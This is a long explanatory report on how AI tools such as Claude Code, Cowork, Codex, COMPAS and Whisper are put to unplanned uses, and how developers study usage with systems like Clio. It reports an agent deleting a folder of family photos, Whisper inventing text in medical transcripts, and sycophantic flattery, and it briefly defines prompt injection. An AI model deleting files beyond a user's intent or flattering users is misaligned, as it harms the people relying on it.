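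Repurposing Claude Code was easy for these users only once they had got used to the terminal, which Anthropic admits many people found intimidating. Cherny told Platformer that one person had installed a terminal just to do a tax return. He treated this as a sign of demand, since people who go to that much trouble probably want the result badly.

Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that the company had expected developers to write code with Claude Code, but they soon used it for "almost everything else". On 12 January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, which can read, edit and create files in a folder the user shares. At first, only Mac users on the $100 and $200 monthly plans could use it. VentureBeat reported that the team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Willison judged it to be much the same product as Claude Code with a friendlier interface, plus an isolated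 virtual machine that keeps the agent away from files the user has not shared.

Cowork therefore changed who could use the agent more than what it could do. This matters for safety because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code and can undo a bad change, while many people have no backup of their photographs. Anthropic warned at launch that Cowork could delete files if it misunderstood an instruction. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the AI system will follow them. Its help page advised users to watch for suspicious behaviour. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who do not program, though he credited the company for its honesty about the danger.

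Early reports about Cowork support the warning about deletion. Nolan reported that by late January Anthropic had added protection against it, after a user accidentally removed files. In February the venture capitalist Nick Davidov alleged that Cowork had deleted a folder holding some 15 years of family photos when he asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. He later reported that Apple's support staff had helped him recover the photos, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. This is one man's account and doesn't show how often such deletions happen. Tidying files was by then an intended use of Cowork, and Anthropic's examples at the launch included sorting a downloads folder, but the hazard remained.

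Users chose the new uses of Claude Code and mostly bore the risk themselves. When Cherny had Cowork book eight flights and five hotels, one hotel cost about $5,000 a night. He was the one travelling, so he noticed and had it rebooked. Davidov's choice also exposed his family to risk, because he used the agent on his wife's computer and the photos belonged to the family.

It seems that Anthropic could have predicted the range of tasks people would use Claude Code for, but did not expect people with no technical background to put up with a terminal to get them done. Cherny had learned from the music request that the tool could do things other than programming. By November 2025 Anthropic was telling developers that they could use its agent software to build legal assistants and finance advisers. Cherny also told Nolan that the company planned to develop strong coding abilities and try them out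 on technical customers before offering them to everyone. The advice to developers came well after Claude Code's release and the interview came later still, so neither proves what the company expected at the outset.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reached a similar point about six months later. The first public version, from 2025, took a request, examined a code repository and returned a proposed change, which left little room for other uses. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, explains in OpenAI's *Codex is for Everyone* (2026) that customers found it hard to set up, so OpenAI moved it onto the customers' own computers.

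In May 2026, Sottiaux said the shift to other tasks had happened in roughly the previous six months, when newer models had become more reliable. He estimated that software engineers spend only 20–30% of their time writing code, and said they had started to use Codex for the rest of their work, such as sorting through bug reports. He realised how much other work Codex could do when he watched a product manager, Alexander Embiricos, prepare a launch. While the two men talked, several of Embiricos's Codex agents kept a plan up to date and messaged colleagues to ask about their progress.

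OpenAI had made this easier by giving Codex access to company documents. The extra background made Codex better at programming, but it also made it useful for other work. Anthropic credits its customers with discovering such uses, whereas Sottiaux says OpenAI's staff, who built Codex, were among the first to use it for other work.

Some of OpenAI's figures seem to conflict. Sottiaux reported that most tasks in Codex no longer involved coding, yet OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put knowledge workers, as distinct from developers, at only about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users. Both can be true if developers give Codex a lot of their non-coding work. Non-developers also use Codex for coding. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what the company's own business staff did with it.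 An accountant who writes a program with a coding tool is a new kind of user, but she is using the tool as its makers intended. The same report counts 137 times as many individual non-developers using Codex in early June 2026 as in August 2025. That figure measures the change in who uses Codex, not how much they repurpose it.

OpenAI then changed its products to support the new uses. In June it added plugins for particular jobs (OpenAI, *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow*, 2026). On 9 July it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that uses Codex technology, and began merging the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). All these numbers come from a company promoting its product, though its decision to rebuild the product around office work is some evidence that the demand was real.

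Using an agent at work spreads the risk across more people than using one to plan a holiday. OpenAI reports that its finance team now closes the monthly accounts in hours instead of days. If an agent gets a figure wrong and nobody catches it, the people who rely on the accounts may suffer more than the employee who chose to use the agent.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, from an earlier generation of systems, is a statistical tool made by the company Northpointe that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It combines the person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire, compares the result with data on other offenders and gives scores from one to ten. Corrections departments were meant to use it in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, but Wisconsin's department also included the scores in the reports judges read before sentencing.

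In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment software, rated him as high risk, and the judge cited this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, and that the court could learn too little about him from a score about groups of offenders.

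The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or to treat it as the determining factor. It also required reports containing the scores to include written warnings to judges that, among other things, the method is secret, the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular individuals, and the tool was developed for the corrections department's needs rather than for sentencing.

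The mismatch matters because treatment staff want to know what might help keep a person out of trouble, while a judge also has to weigh how serious the crime was. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, quotes a Californian judge who said that a man who had abused a child every day for a year might score as low risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk might score as high risk. The judge thought the risk factors were a better guide to the conditions of probation than to whether someone should be in prison.

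ProPublica's account of Paul Zilly is better evidence than Loomis's case that a COMPAS score can lengthen a sentence. The judge in Loomis's case later maintained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the lawyers had agreed on a year in the county jail, but another Wisconsin judge saw his scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that originally if he had not had the score.

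ProPublica also found that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. The effect of a wrong label depends on how the score is used. A score that is too high may lead to unnecessary counselling when used in treatment planning, but the same score can lead to prison when used at sentencing.

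The corrections department and the judges chose the new use, and defendants bore most of the risk, although the public would bear it if a dangerous person scored too low. Northpointe anticipated this use. Brennan told ProPublica that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but gradually softened because so many decisions are made there. The judges also had a reasonable case for using the scores. Without them, they would still have had to guess at each defendant's risk, and the Wisconsin court approved of using scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison.

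The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online, who read only a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

### Whisper in medicine

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. Anyone could download it and build it into other products. The French company Nabla adapted it for a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the medical notes. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, Associated Press: *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*).

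Whisper was built to transcribe speech, so in this case only the setting was new. In its published description of the model, OpenAI had advised against using it in "high-risk domains" where errors could lead to bad decisions, and had disclosed that it might produce words nobody had spoken. This happens because the model uses predictions of which words are likely as well as the audio itself. During a pause or a burst of noise, it may continue with a plausible sentence.

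*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the speech-to-text model Whisper invents text. The researchers ran it in 2023 on more than 13,000 short recordings, some of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or false claims about a person. In one, a remark about a boy and an umbrella became a passage about a knife and killing. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, who pause for longer.

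A consultation is much longer than one clip, so even a 1% error rate per recording could matter. If that rate applied and errors were independent, the transcript of a visit cut into 50 segments would have about a 40% chance of containing some invented text. This is only a rough guide to medical practice, because the recordings were not consultations and Nabla had trained its version further on medical speech. Doctors are also supposed to check the draft. But Nabla deleted the original audio, citing data safety, so a doctor who was unsure of a sentence a week later could check it only against memory.

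Nabla and the health systems chose this use, but patients bore much of the risk. Patients may agree to a recording without being able to judge the software behind it. OpenAI, the developer, had described the problem in writing, but it had little power to make anyone follow its advice because it had given the model away.

That advice also left out the potential benefits to hospitals. Doctors spend hours on notes, and tired doctors typing from memory make mistakes too. In a randomised trial at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, doctors using Nabla's tool spent roughly a tenth less time on each note than doctors without an AI tool. They also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial assessed the finished product, so its results don't show how many of the errors came from the speech model. OpenAI released newer transcription models in March 2025, so the 1% figure does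 not necessarily apply to current systems.

### Taking a risk and passing it on

A person who uses a coding agent to plan their own trip gets the benefit, sees the itinerary and can stop using the agent if the itinerary is bad. When a court or a hospital repurposes a system, the benefits and the errors often go to different people. A hospital may save a doctor's time while the patient bears the consequences of a sentence the system invented. Loomis could not stop the court from using the score in his case, and he never saw how Northpointe had weighted his answers.

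This also affects how much can be learned from continued use. Cherny's continued use of Cowork for travel is fair evidence that it works for him, because a mistake would disrupt his own trip. A hospital may keep using a transcription tool for years because it saves money, even if it makes the notes worse, since patients rarely read their notes closely enough to complain. Continued use by an institution is weaker evidence of safety unless somebody also checks how the tool affects the people it is used on.

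The division has exceptions. Davidov was a private individual, but the files at risk were his wife's. Some errors in personal use also stay hidden for a long time, such as a mistake in a tax return that the authorities find two years later. Institutions can also offer protections that individuals lack. Zilly had a lawyer, an appeal and a judge who admitted that the score had swayed him. A regulator can also find 40 health systems far more easily than it can find everyone who has asked a chatbot about a rash.

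The two settings also differ in who receives the warnings. Anthropic's notice that Cowork might delete files went to the people about to hand over their files, even if some did not understand it. OpenAI's advice about Whisper went to software developers choosing a speech model, and the warnings Wisconsin now requires go to judges, but neither group bears the consequences of ignoring them.

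## How developers see what their systems are used for

A developer may hear by chance that someone has used its coding assistant to find wedding photos. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also study usage data, the records of how people use a released system. A telephone manager could classify a sample of calls in 1909, but usage data is harder to study because people send millions of messages a day to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. Many concern illnesses, debts or business secrets that users would not want the company's staff to read.

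In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Other developers have built similar systems, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes most of the prompts and settings, so outsiders can follow how Anthropic's system works.

### From a conversation to a category

Clio starts with a random sample. Anthropic can sample whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of selection. It can also sample Claude's replies and keep the latest sampled reply from each conversation. Long conversations contain more replies, so this second method is more likely to pick them, and a use that takes 40 exchanges will look more common than it would under the first.

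Suppose the sample includes a conversation in which Ruth Pell, a beekeeper in Ashcombe, pastes in three months of hive notes and asks which colony is most likely to swarm. A small, cheap version of Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted overall. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ruth's conversation becomes "The user asked for help predicting from hive inspection notes which bee colony might swarm."

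Another model turns this summary into a list of 768 numbers, which act like coordinates on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions, so Ruth's is close to one about treating a hive for mites. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into k groups, aiming to minimise the total squared distance between the summaries and their groups' centres. It picks k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic chooses k, which can be many thousands, but nobody gives the algorithm a list of topics. The company keeps the exact values of k secret because spammers could use them to work out how much they could send without forming their own group.

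Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a more capable version of Claude reads 50 summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then writes a short description and a name that distinguishes the group from similar ones. Ruth's group might be named "Advise on beekeeping and hive management". Claude then checks the description for private information on a five-point scale, and the description passes if it could fit at least a few thousand people.

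Finally, Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each group to the best-fitting one, and repeats until only a few dozen categories remain at the top. Ruth's group might fall under "Care for animals" and then "Give practical advice on home and hobbies". An analyst can see these labels and the number of conversations behind them, but can't open Ruth's chat. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

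### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

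These figures are less relevant to unplanned uses than they seem, because in both tests the researchers supplied the broad topics and Clio only had to match its own small groups to them. When Clio also had to come up with the broad topics, the researchers inspected the results and judged them sensible, with some odd exceptions. For instance, many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category that also covered technical troubleshooting.

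The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their group. The summaries' most common fault was omitting some of the requests in a long conversation. This could hide repurposing, since a person may try something new halfway through a chat. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, cover several topics, yet each goes into only one group.

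The researchers found identifying information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model did this grading too, though it had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples.

### Finding uses that nobody listed

If an analyst sorts conversations into "coding", "writing" and "other", Ruth's conversation goes into "other", along with any like it. Clio groups conversations before anyone names the groups, so a thousand conversations with beekeepers can show up as a category even if nobody at Anthropic thought to look for one. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a summary for general readers, lists some of the less expected groups the tool found, including dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints.

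Grouping conversations can also reveal a use that nobody could recognise from a single one. In September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but together the accounts were producing spam, and Anthropic removed them.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks it had not thought to test for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. The safety team used the results to refine its protections and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations that touched on US politics, then ran Clio on those.

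There is little evidence that these searches found unforeseen harms. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as generating campaign material, which its usage policy already banned. Tamkin and colleagues don't describe any harm from computer use that surprised the company. Clio's discovery of the spam network is better evidence that it can find things people would otherwise miss.

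Anthropic still uses the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company reports that it has extended this kind of analysis from chats to programming, in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. It also let outsiders design studies in a spring 2026 pilot. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only the grouped results.

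In the pilot, Anthropic found that Claude's answers depend heavily on how a researcher words the question. A badly worded question can create misleading categories that nobody can check against the conversations, and Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results for this reason. It also told the researchers in its guidance that Claude tends to overstate harms, partly because Claude's instructions slightly favour group names that point to harmful behaviour. The published accuracy figures cover only the topic of a conversation, not judgements about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Bottom-up grouping is better for discovering uses, but two runs on the same data produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a use is.

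### What the privacy threshold hides

A minimum group size protects Ruth if she is one of very few people asking about swarms, but it also hides what the group is doing. Clio may drop the group or merge it with others. The algorithm may also have put their conversations in a larger group from the start, because it has to assign every summary to some group. Suppose ten conversations about swarming end up in a group of 5,000 about animals. Claude names the group from 50 randomly chosen summaries, and there is only about a one in ten chance that any of them is about swarming.

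Missing Ruth's question does no harm, but in the same way developers could miss ten people asking how to poison a neighbour's bees. Dangerous uses are often rare because few people want to do serious harm, yet one successful attempt may matter more than thousands of crossword hints.

A prohibited use can be very rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, or about five conversations. Anthropic knew to look for these, but five conversations would probably never have formed a visible group on their own. For comparison, a large study of ChatGPT returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

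Anthropic's safety team uses a version of Clio that has no minimum group sizes or final privacy check and lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. The minimum group sizes therefore limit outside researchers more than the company. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

### Uses the developer cannot see

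A model running on a user's own computer does not have to send any record to its developer. OpenAI released Whisper for anyone to download, so it could not fully track from its own servers where people used the model or what they transcribed.

A developer may have agreed not to examine some uses of its systems, even when they run on its own servers. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's business customers from their published results, as did the 2026 pilot. These customers include users of Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations whose contracts bar Anthropic from keeping their data. These gaps matter because hospitals and other institutions whose new uses put other people at risk are more likely to be business customers than consumer subscribers.

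Keeping no data also makes misuse harder to catch. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that criminals have stolen business customers' login details, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. In September 2026 the company announced a compromise that keeps the records needed to detect misuse in cloud storage the customer controls. It planned to introduce this in stages from the autumn. This should help catch criminals, but it does not by itself add these customers to public research on how people use Claude.

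Products built on a model also hide the user's purpose from the model's developer. If a bank runs its help desk on Claude and a customer asks for a recipe, the request reaches Anthropic as traffic from the bank. The bank may know much more about the customer than Anthropic does, but it has no particular reason to report such requests.

Conversation records also don't show what people do with the output afterwards. A chatbot's records may show that somebody asked for a summary of a job applicant's CV, but not whether a manager rejected the applicant because of it. Similarly, even a perfect log of COMPAS scores might never have shown that judges were using them in sentencing.

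Intentions are also hard to read from a transcript. A person can present a harmful request as a harmless one, or split a project between several companies' models so that each developer sees only an innocent part.

### Public chat logs and interviews

Public collections of conversations let outsiders read what people typed, which Anthropic's grouped results do not. Researchers collected the million conversations in WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is about as large, came from a website where people compare models. Anyone can check a category in these collections against the original text, so the researchers in Anthropic's pilot used WildChat to test their questions.

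The people who contribute to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are not typical users. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test a model's limits. Some of the Stanford, Oxford and METR questions worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

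Combining several sources may reduce this problem. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, pools 24,521 conversations with 52 models, which 5,000 users agreed to share. Anka Reuel, one of its leaders, objects that no independent source can confirm the companies' own reports (Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*). The Observatory is an independent source, but its sample is a tenth the size of a single study in Anthropic's pilot, and its conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before many people used AI agents for office work.

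Users can also donate their conversation histories. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, recommended in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that AI companies build tools for this. These histories can show how the same person's use develops, whereas each study in Anthropic's pilot drew a new random sample from a limited period. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which participants followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the study period. Some new uses may therefore start with the model's suggestion rather than the user's idea, which would be hard to see from a count of topics.

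Interviews can show what happened after a chat, much as they explained puzzling transactions in the M-Pesa pilot. Anthropic tried them on a much larger scale in December 2025, when it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about how they used AI and their hopes and fears about it. *anthropic research subject #80,508*, written by one of the participants, reports that more than 80,000 people in 159 countries took part. But interviews depend on memory and honesty, and someone who uses a chatbot for fraud is unlikely to say so. Interviews are most useful for explaining a use already found in the records, or for learning about one the developer can't observe.

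### Whether this is surveillance

Clio is open to the objection that ELIZA's users made to Weizenbaum, that studying their conversations amounts to spying. People tell chatbots things they would not tell an employer or a neighbour, and many may not realise that another copy of the model could later read the conversation. A system that can summarise millions of private conversations would also be useful to a government looking for dissidents. Even a group description without names might expose something sensitive about a small community.

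Anthropic tries to protect users' privacy mainly by aggregating their data. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that, in research, employees have no access to the raw conversations and every result must represent a range of users. The company compares this to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a topic without showing who searched. On this view, knowing that many people ask about debt does not harm any of them and could help the developer make its advice on debt safer.

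This is a good reply if aggregation protects privacy, but the evidence on that is mixed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups in the 2026 pilot and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of invented patients' chats. They argue that the Imperial audit does not rule out such an attack. Anthropic considers this type of attack possible but impractical against its real system.

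Clio's privacy also depends on Claude following instructions, which nobody can guarantee mathematically. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system at Google that does offer a guarantee, called differential privacy. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any set of possible results E, the system M must satisfy

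Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set how strict the protection is. In plain terms, the published results must be almost as likely without Ruth's conversation as with it, so they can reveal very little about her. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to its counts and describing each group with keywords from a limited list, of about 200 in some versions. The list would probably not include "swarm". A guarantee that no single conversation can noticeably change the results also means that the results cannot reveal a use that occurs only once.

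The defence that results are aggregated does not apply to the version Anthropic uses for safety, because its results can lead authorised staff to a particular account. Users also cannot entirely opt out of safety analysis. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) states that the company may analyse conversations flagged for safety review, and train its safety models on them, regardless of the user's choice about training. Anthropic therefore has to defend this version as justified monitoring, with limits on who can see the results and human review before it closes an account. That defence is reasonable for a network of spammers, but ordinary users have to trust the company's judgement about whom to investigate.

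People's objections also depend on who is watching. In November 2026 Anthropic released a workplace tool, which *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) called surveillance. Unlike Anthropic, an employer can fire the people it monitors, and it has fewer people to monitor.

Better privacy will make some uses harder to find. The Imperial team linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, although not to any person. In response, Anthropic planned to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The new minimums would better protect Ruth's privacy, but they would also make it harder to detect someone trying to poison her bees.

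## What usage data show about demand, and what they miss

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the largest studies of how people use AI systems. The studies show that consumers mainly ask chatbots for practical advice, information and help with writing, and that personal use makes up a growing share. Developers use such results partly to decide what to build next. They look for latent demand, which becomes visible only when people use an existing product for something it wasn't designed to do, as when people used Claude Code to tidy their files. But use also depends on what a system does well, what it refuses to do and what else the user can afford. People may therefore want something badly but rarely use AI for it, or often use AI for something that is a poor substitute for what they wanted.

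### How people use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from OpenAI and Harvard, covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read the messages. An automated classifier sorted a representative sample into 24 topics, which the team combined into broader groups.

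Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common work task, while programming and self-expression each had a small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages.

The number of work messages also rose, only more slowly, so their smaller share does not mean people were giving up on ChatGPT for work. The study covered only consumer plans. When employees moved their work to a company's business account, those messages would have dropped out of the data, and the remaining messages would have looked more personal. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from this.

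The team also classified messages by what the user was trying to do. About 49% were "asking" for information or advice, and 40% were "doing", where the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something such as a draft or a program. The remaining 11% were "expressing", which included personal reflection and play.

OpenAI has since begun publishing regular figures, called Signals, which continue the trend. In October, Rijo reported that work had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests (*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice took first place with 28.1% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Users now seek information in about one message in five, but Southern points out that this share has risen less than OpenAI's earlier data suggested (*ChatGPT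 Data*, 2026).

### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how Claude is used. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude read transcripts from November 2025 and label each as work, personal use or education. For the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million Claude.ai and API conversations from 5 to 12 February.

Between the two samples, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, leaving work at about 46% in both. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries, and says a wave of new sign-ups from about February brought in more casual users.

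An independent study makes the first explanation plausible. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on ChatGPT conversations from the year to June 2026, shared by a panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Their questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break. The second explanation fits Anthropic's own data, in which personal matters made up 44% of conversations for the newest users and 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. Personal use could therefore have risen without any individual changing their habits.

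Anthropic's records also leave out everyone who tried Claude and gave up. More experienced users had more successful conversations than new ones, by Claude's own assessment, but the company warns that people who kept failing may have stopped using Claude before February.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously. Personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, a gap twice as large as the rise in personal use between November and February. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each covered about a week, including a weekend. A sample from one week in mid-April would have made tax advice look much more common than it is for most of the year.

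### What the Cowork figures measure

Anthropic classified 1.2 million sessions of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May 2026. The largest category, with 33.4% of sessions, was business process and operations, which includes combining scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting followed with 16.4%, then software development with 8.7%. Personal assistance, hobbies and companionship together made up about 5%.

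Anthropic's list of 20 categories had none for finance, marketing or human resources, so much of that work went under operations. Anthropic acknowledges that this is probably part of the reason the operations category is so large. Its size therefore doesn't show that office workers mostly want help with operations. If Anthropic added a category for finance, operations would shrink even if every customer went on doing the same work.

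The sampling also distorts the shares. Anthropic collected sessions up to a fixed maximum per hour, which gives quiet hours too much weight. As a hypothetical example, suppose the maximum is 1,000. People start 10,000 sessions in a busy hour, 40% of them about operations, and 1,000 in a quiet hour, 10% of them about operations. The true share over the two hours is 4,100 out of 11,000, or 37%. Sampling 1,000 sessions from each hour gives 500 out of 2,000, or 25%. Anthropic describes the real effect only as leaving busy hours "somewhat underrepresented". The hourly maximum also means the study can't show whether use of Cowork grew.

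Around 11 May the shares of the categories shifted, and Anthropic thought the pattern looked more like a change in its labelling software than a change in what customers did. Comparing April with late May would therefore have shown a change in demand that probably never happened. Anthropic used only the three weeks after the shift, which sensibly avoided mixing two sets of labels but does not establish that the newer labels were more accurate.

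### Whether people want what they use

Even perfect usage counts would show only what people did with the product they had. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,049 research sessions to learn why scientists use Claude more for some tasks than others. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, although the company estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). When Anthropic asked scientists which activities matter most to their results, they ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis.

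Scientists probably use Claude for the tasks it can do well. A Korean summary of Anthropic's study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that Anthropic surveyed 528 researchers and had a language model score how well AI could perform each research task. Scientists used Claude for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks two to four times as much as would be expected from the time they spend on them. They hardly used it for the lowest fifth, which included most physical work. A chemist may badly want someone to run her experiments overnight, but usage data won't show this because she has no reason to ask a chatbot to do it.

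Low use does not prove that people want help they aren't getting. Some scientists may prefer to think of their own ideas, however good Claude becomes at suggesting them. The study can't separate this preference from doubts about Claude's ability.

New features also change what people ask for. After OpenAI released a better image model in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving multimedia rose to 7.8%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), though people presumably wanted images before then. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a study of 300 people who donated their chat histories, participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of the others. A voice may make people more sociable, or people who want company may choose to speak. If the voice creates some of the wish for company, a developer who counts companion use as demand is partly measuring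 the effect of its own design.

Refusals distort the record in the other direction, by hiding demand. The developer's log includes a refused request at least the first time, but the user may then give up, disguise the request or take it to a competitor. When Latitude began filtering AI Dungeon, some players cancelled their subscriptions, so its data did not include anything they went on to write elsewhere. A low count of a banned use may mean that few people wanted it or that the ban worked.

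Published data can also omit part of what the developer sees. Before Anthropic gave results to the outside researchers in its spring 2026 pilot, it altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers what it had changed, and says the changes affected less than 5% of conversations in each study. This is reasonable, since sharing those categories would help people evade the safeguards, but it means outsiders know less about demand for forbidden uses than about demand for permitted ones.

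Developers also treat users' approval as a sign of value. OpenAI cites high ratings for "asking" messages as evidence that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The ratings are evidence that people liked the answers, but it is harder to tell whether the answers helped them, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should push back. For example, someone may give a high rating to an answer that calls her business plan brilliant, then lose her savings when the plan fails.

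People also rarely test the answers within the chat. In a Rutgers University study, only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of these conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, but a developer can't assume that an unchallenged answer was right.

Some people may also turn to AI because they cannot get professional help. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom they recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Health was the largest topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). The researchers suggest that ChatGPT explains symptoms and medicines to people for whom a doctor is expensive or hard to reach. On this reading,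 many of these users want a doctor and use a chatbot as a substitute.

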